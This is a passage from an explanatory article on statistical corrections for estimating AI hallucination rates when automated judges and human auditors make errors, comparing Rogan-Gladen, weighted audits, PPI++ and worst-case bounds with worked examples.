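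Model A's rate isn't really fixed either. If its 2% came from 4 flags among 200 true statements, its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 11%, which overlaps with B's interval. Auditing 800 true statements from each model would separate them, with intervals of about 8.9% to 10.7% for A and 2.5% to 7.4% for B. (These intervals treat the observed rates as exact, which is reasonable if the full evaluation covers tens of thousands of statements.)

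Sampling only the flagged statements would give a more precise estimate with less work. In the example, 50 of every 164 statements flagged for Model B are false, so an audit of 200 randomly chosen flagged statements would find about 61 false ones. The share of flagged statements that are false would then lie between 24% and 37%, which puts B's true rate between 4% and 6%. This interval is much narrower because the uncertainty applies only to the 16.4% of statements that were flagged. However, the method works only if the evaluation flags every false statement.

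The Rogan-Gladen formula is especially sensitive to errors in the estimated false-alarm rate when hallucinations are rare. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews. Expert annotators found a hallucination in 20 of them (1.7%). One detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, a raw rate of 23.4%. Correcting for its false-alarm rate of 22.1% gives 1.7%, but an audit that put the false-alarm rate at 20% would give 4.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 3 of the 20 and raised only about 3 false alarms, so its raw count was almost exactly right. When hallucinations are this rare, a better detector may help more than a larger audit.

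### Auditing only what was flagged

An audit that covers only flagged items removes false alarms but leaves missed fabrications uncounted, so the corrected rate is too low. Medical researchers call the general problem verification bias, which arises when a patient's test result affects whether the patient gets the definitive examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with positive results get that examination, the test seems to miss almost no one.

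*MAM-AI* (2026) evaluates a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A detector called Lynx checked 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 reread every answer that Lynx had failed. Only 36% to 57% of Lynx's flags were right, so the second step removed many false alarms. But GPT-5 didn't reread the answers that Lynx had passed, so the final rate is accurate only if Lynx missed very little.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the passed items too and weight the results. In this invented example, an evaluation has flagged 1,500 of 10,000 claims:

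| Verdict | Claims | Audited | False in the audit | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 300 | 180 | 900 |
| Passed | 8,500 | 300 | 12 | 340 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 192 | 1,240 |

Each audited flag stands for 5 claims, and each audited pass for about 28. The weighted rate is 12.4%, with a 95% interval of about 10.3% to 14.5%. Auditing only the flags would have given 9%, and ignoring the weights would have given 192 out of 600, or 32%. The Begg and Greenes correction in medicine uses the same idea. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it as using the proportions among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients have the condition.

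Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 12 errors among the passed claims. If the audit had found none in 300, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, or 85 claims. For a model with only 100 known false claims, another 85 could nearly double the rate. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* reports this weakness in a simulation study of medical tests.

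Evaluators can also group the items by the model's stated confidence and label a sample from each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, where the full answer key gave an accuracy of 80.5%. With 200 labels, a simple random sample would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping by confidence lowered that to 2.5 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group got the same number. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because they only define the groups.

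### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating $a$ and $b$, an evaluator can measure the judge's average error directly and subtract it. This is the idea behind *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of automatic ones. Applied to a hallucination rate, it works like this:

1. An AI judge scores all 10,000 claims and flags 15% of them.
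2. People audit a random sample of 400 claims. They find 50 false ones, while the judge had flagged 62. It had raised 26 false alarms and missed 14 fabrications.
3. The judge's average error is therefore (62 − 50)/400, or 3 percentage points too high.
4. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate gives 12%.

The judge may be so noisy that subtracting its full average error adds more uncertainty than it removes. A refined version, called PPI++, therefore decides how much weight to give the judge. Let $\bar t$ be the rate that people found in the audited sample, $\bar r$ the judge's rate on the same sample, and $r$ the judge's rate on all the other claims. Then

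$$\hat h = \bar t + \lambda\,(r - \bar r)$$

With $\lambda$ = 1 this is the basic method, and with $\lambda$ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.52. The judge flagged 15.5% of the audited claims but 15% overall, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more false claims than usual, so the estimate moves from 12.5% to 12.2%. All four methods below use the same 400 audited claims:

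| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone, without the judge | 12.5% | 9.3% to 15.7% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 12.0% | 8.8% to 15.2% |
| PPI++ | 12.2% | 9.6% to 14.9% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 11.7% | 7.2% to 16.2% |

The basic method is barely better than using the audit without the judge, and Rogan-Gladen is worse. PPI++ is about as precise as auditing 600 claims without the judge.

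These figures assume that the audited claims are a random sample of this model's claims and that the people checking them are always right. They also assume that errors are independent, but a biography that confuses two people will contain several false claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers instead of single comparisons. For hallucination rates, the equivalent is to resample whole responses, which usually gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

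How much the judge reduces human work depends on how closely its verdicts track the auditors'. In the example, their correlation is 0.59, which reduces the work by about a third. Evaluators usually estimate this correlation from a small pilot, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns that if the pilot overestimates it, they will plan too few human reviews.

### Which correction is best?

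Researchers disagree about whether to use Rogan-Gladen or a prediction-powered method for AI judges, largely because they assume different things about where the audited items come from.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favor PPI++. They prove that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, even the basic prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, by comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The audit used 10% of the votes, or 40 to 50 per comparison. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. Even the PPI++ intervals were too wide to show which model people preferred, since the true win rates were between 45% and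 52%.

Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen for cases where the audited items have a different true rate from the items being scored. The judge in the example above wrongly flags 7.4% of true claims and misses 28% of false ones. If it scores a new batch in which 30% of the claims are false, it will flag 26.8%. Subtracting the old average error of 3 points gives 23.8%, which is too low, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 30%. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of such shifts, Rogan-Gladen was the only method compared that did not become biased.

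Lee and colleagues' argument requires $a$ and $b$ to stay the same, which is plausible for a new batch from the same model but often false for a different model. Fiedler therefore recommends auditing each model separately and using PPI++. No method in the comparison is reliable when the judge is as poor as it was on the biology questions. There, separate audits with PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of the true 4.8, and most of the intervals excluded the true difference.

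PPI++ can also do worse than the audit alone when the audit is very small. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between automatic and trusted labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of trusted labels. With 50 trusted labels, the minimum is about 0.14. Most AI judges should reach that correlation, though perhaps not on the hardest material.

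*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for small audits that estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the audit supports. This introduces a small bias but reduces random scatter. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped items by the judge's confidence. With enough labels the advantage disappears, because the scatter shrinks while any bias from a wrong range remains.

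Their analysis also implies that, at a true hallucination rate of 5%, a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate $a$ distorts the result 19 times as much as a one-point mistake in $b$. An evaluator who uses Rogan-Gladen on a model that rarely hallucinates should therefore prioritize measuring the false-alarm rate accurately.

It may even be better to drop the judge and spend all the human effort on checking the model directly. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, for a judge that recognizes true and false statements equally well, a Rogan-Gladen correction beats human checking alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. That threshold applies in the most favorable case, where half the statements are false. If only 5% are false, it rises to about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another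 benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having eight models judge one another's answers. A correction of this type needed fewer human labels than a direct audit in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a harder test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge can reach that accuracy by accepting nearly every answer from a strong model, so the figure is little evidence that it can find errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that AI judges of programming feedback recognized over 96% of the valid outputs but under 25% of the invalid ones.

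### Limits without an audit

If no audit is possible, an evaluator can still report the lowest and highest possible hallucination rate. Suppose a source contradicts 6% of a model's claims, does not cover 14% and supports the rest. If those labels are right and supported claims are true, the rate lies between 6% and 20%, depending on how many of the uncovered claims are false. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) credits Manski with worst-case bounds of this kind for missing data.

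Two models can normally be ranked only when their intervals do not overlap. A second model with 22% contradicted and 10% not found would certainly be worse than the first, since its rate is at least 22%. A second model with 10% contradicted and 12% not found has an interval of 10% to 22%, so it could be better or worse.

When two models share undecided claims, a comparison between them can sometimes be settled even if their separate intervals overlap. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows this for classifiers by bounding the difference directly. Suppose both models made 100 claims, and all 12 of the second model's undecided claims are also among the first model's 14. Those 12 add the same number of errors to both models, so only the other two can affect the difference. If the second model has 4 more claims already known to be false, it has 2 to 4 more false claims in total.

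Bounds like these are often too wide to be useful, as *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) found for classifiers with missing labels. A small audit of the undecided claims quickly narrows the bounds. If people check 100 of those claims and find 30 false, the first model's rate is about 10.2%, with an interval of roughly 9% to 11.5%.

Adding more AI judges doesn't have the same effect. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without outside information about the judges' accuracy, their verdicts are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%, however many of them agree. They may all have learned the same mistakes. But it helps to know even the minimum accuracy of a judge. If a judge flags at most a share $a_{\max}$ of true claims and misses at most a share $b_{\max}$ of false ones, then

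$$\frac{r-a_{\max}}{1-a_{\max}} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-b_{\max}}$$

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. For a judge that flags 15% of claims, with at most 10% false alarms and 30% missed fabrications, the true rate is between 5.6% and 21.4%.

### When the auditors are wrong

Every correction so far treats the auditors' verdicts as correct. If auditors wrongly reject 3% of true claims and catch every false one, an actual false-claim rate of 5% is measured as 7.9%. A larger audit would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

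Auditors sometimes disagree with each other. In an audit of 120 examples for *HIVE* (2026), a hallucination detector, two annotators gave the same verdict on 94%. The automatic labels matched the final human verdict almost as often, on 92.5%, so some of the errors attributed to them may be the auditors' own.

Auditors who can see the judge's verdict may also accept it without checking. The judge's measured error rates then fall towards zero, and the correction disappears even though the judge is no better. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the rubber-stamp effect and suggests planting known errors in the material to see whether auditors catch them. It is simpler to hide the judge's verdict until the auditors have given their own.

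In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) correct the auditors' errors in much the same way as the judge's. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert rechecks a random part of it. Suppose the judge flags 15% of all claims. On the audited sample, its rate is 3 points higher than the annotators', and on the rechecked part, the annotators' rate is 1 point higher than the expert's. In the simplest version of the method, the corrected rate is 15 − 3 − 1, or 11%.

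In simulations and tests on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, their full method had a typical error 10% to 17% lower than using the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels contained useful information. It still assumes that the expert is right. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) combines several fallible labels instead of requiring a perfect one, but this needs further assumptions about how annotators make mistakes.

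Chew and Williams let the expert concentrate on cases where the annotators disagree, but the cases where they agree must also have a known chance of being rechecked. Many teams send only disagreements to an expert, so any mistake that both annotators made remains in the final rate.
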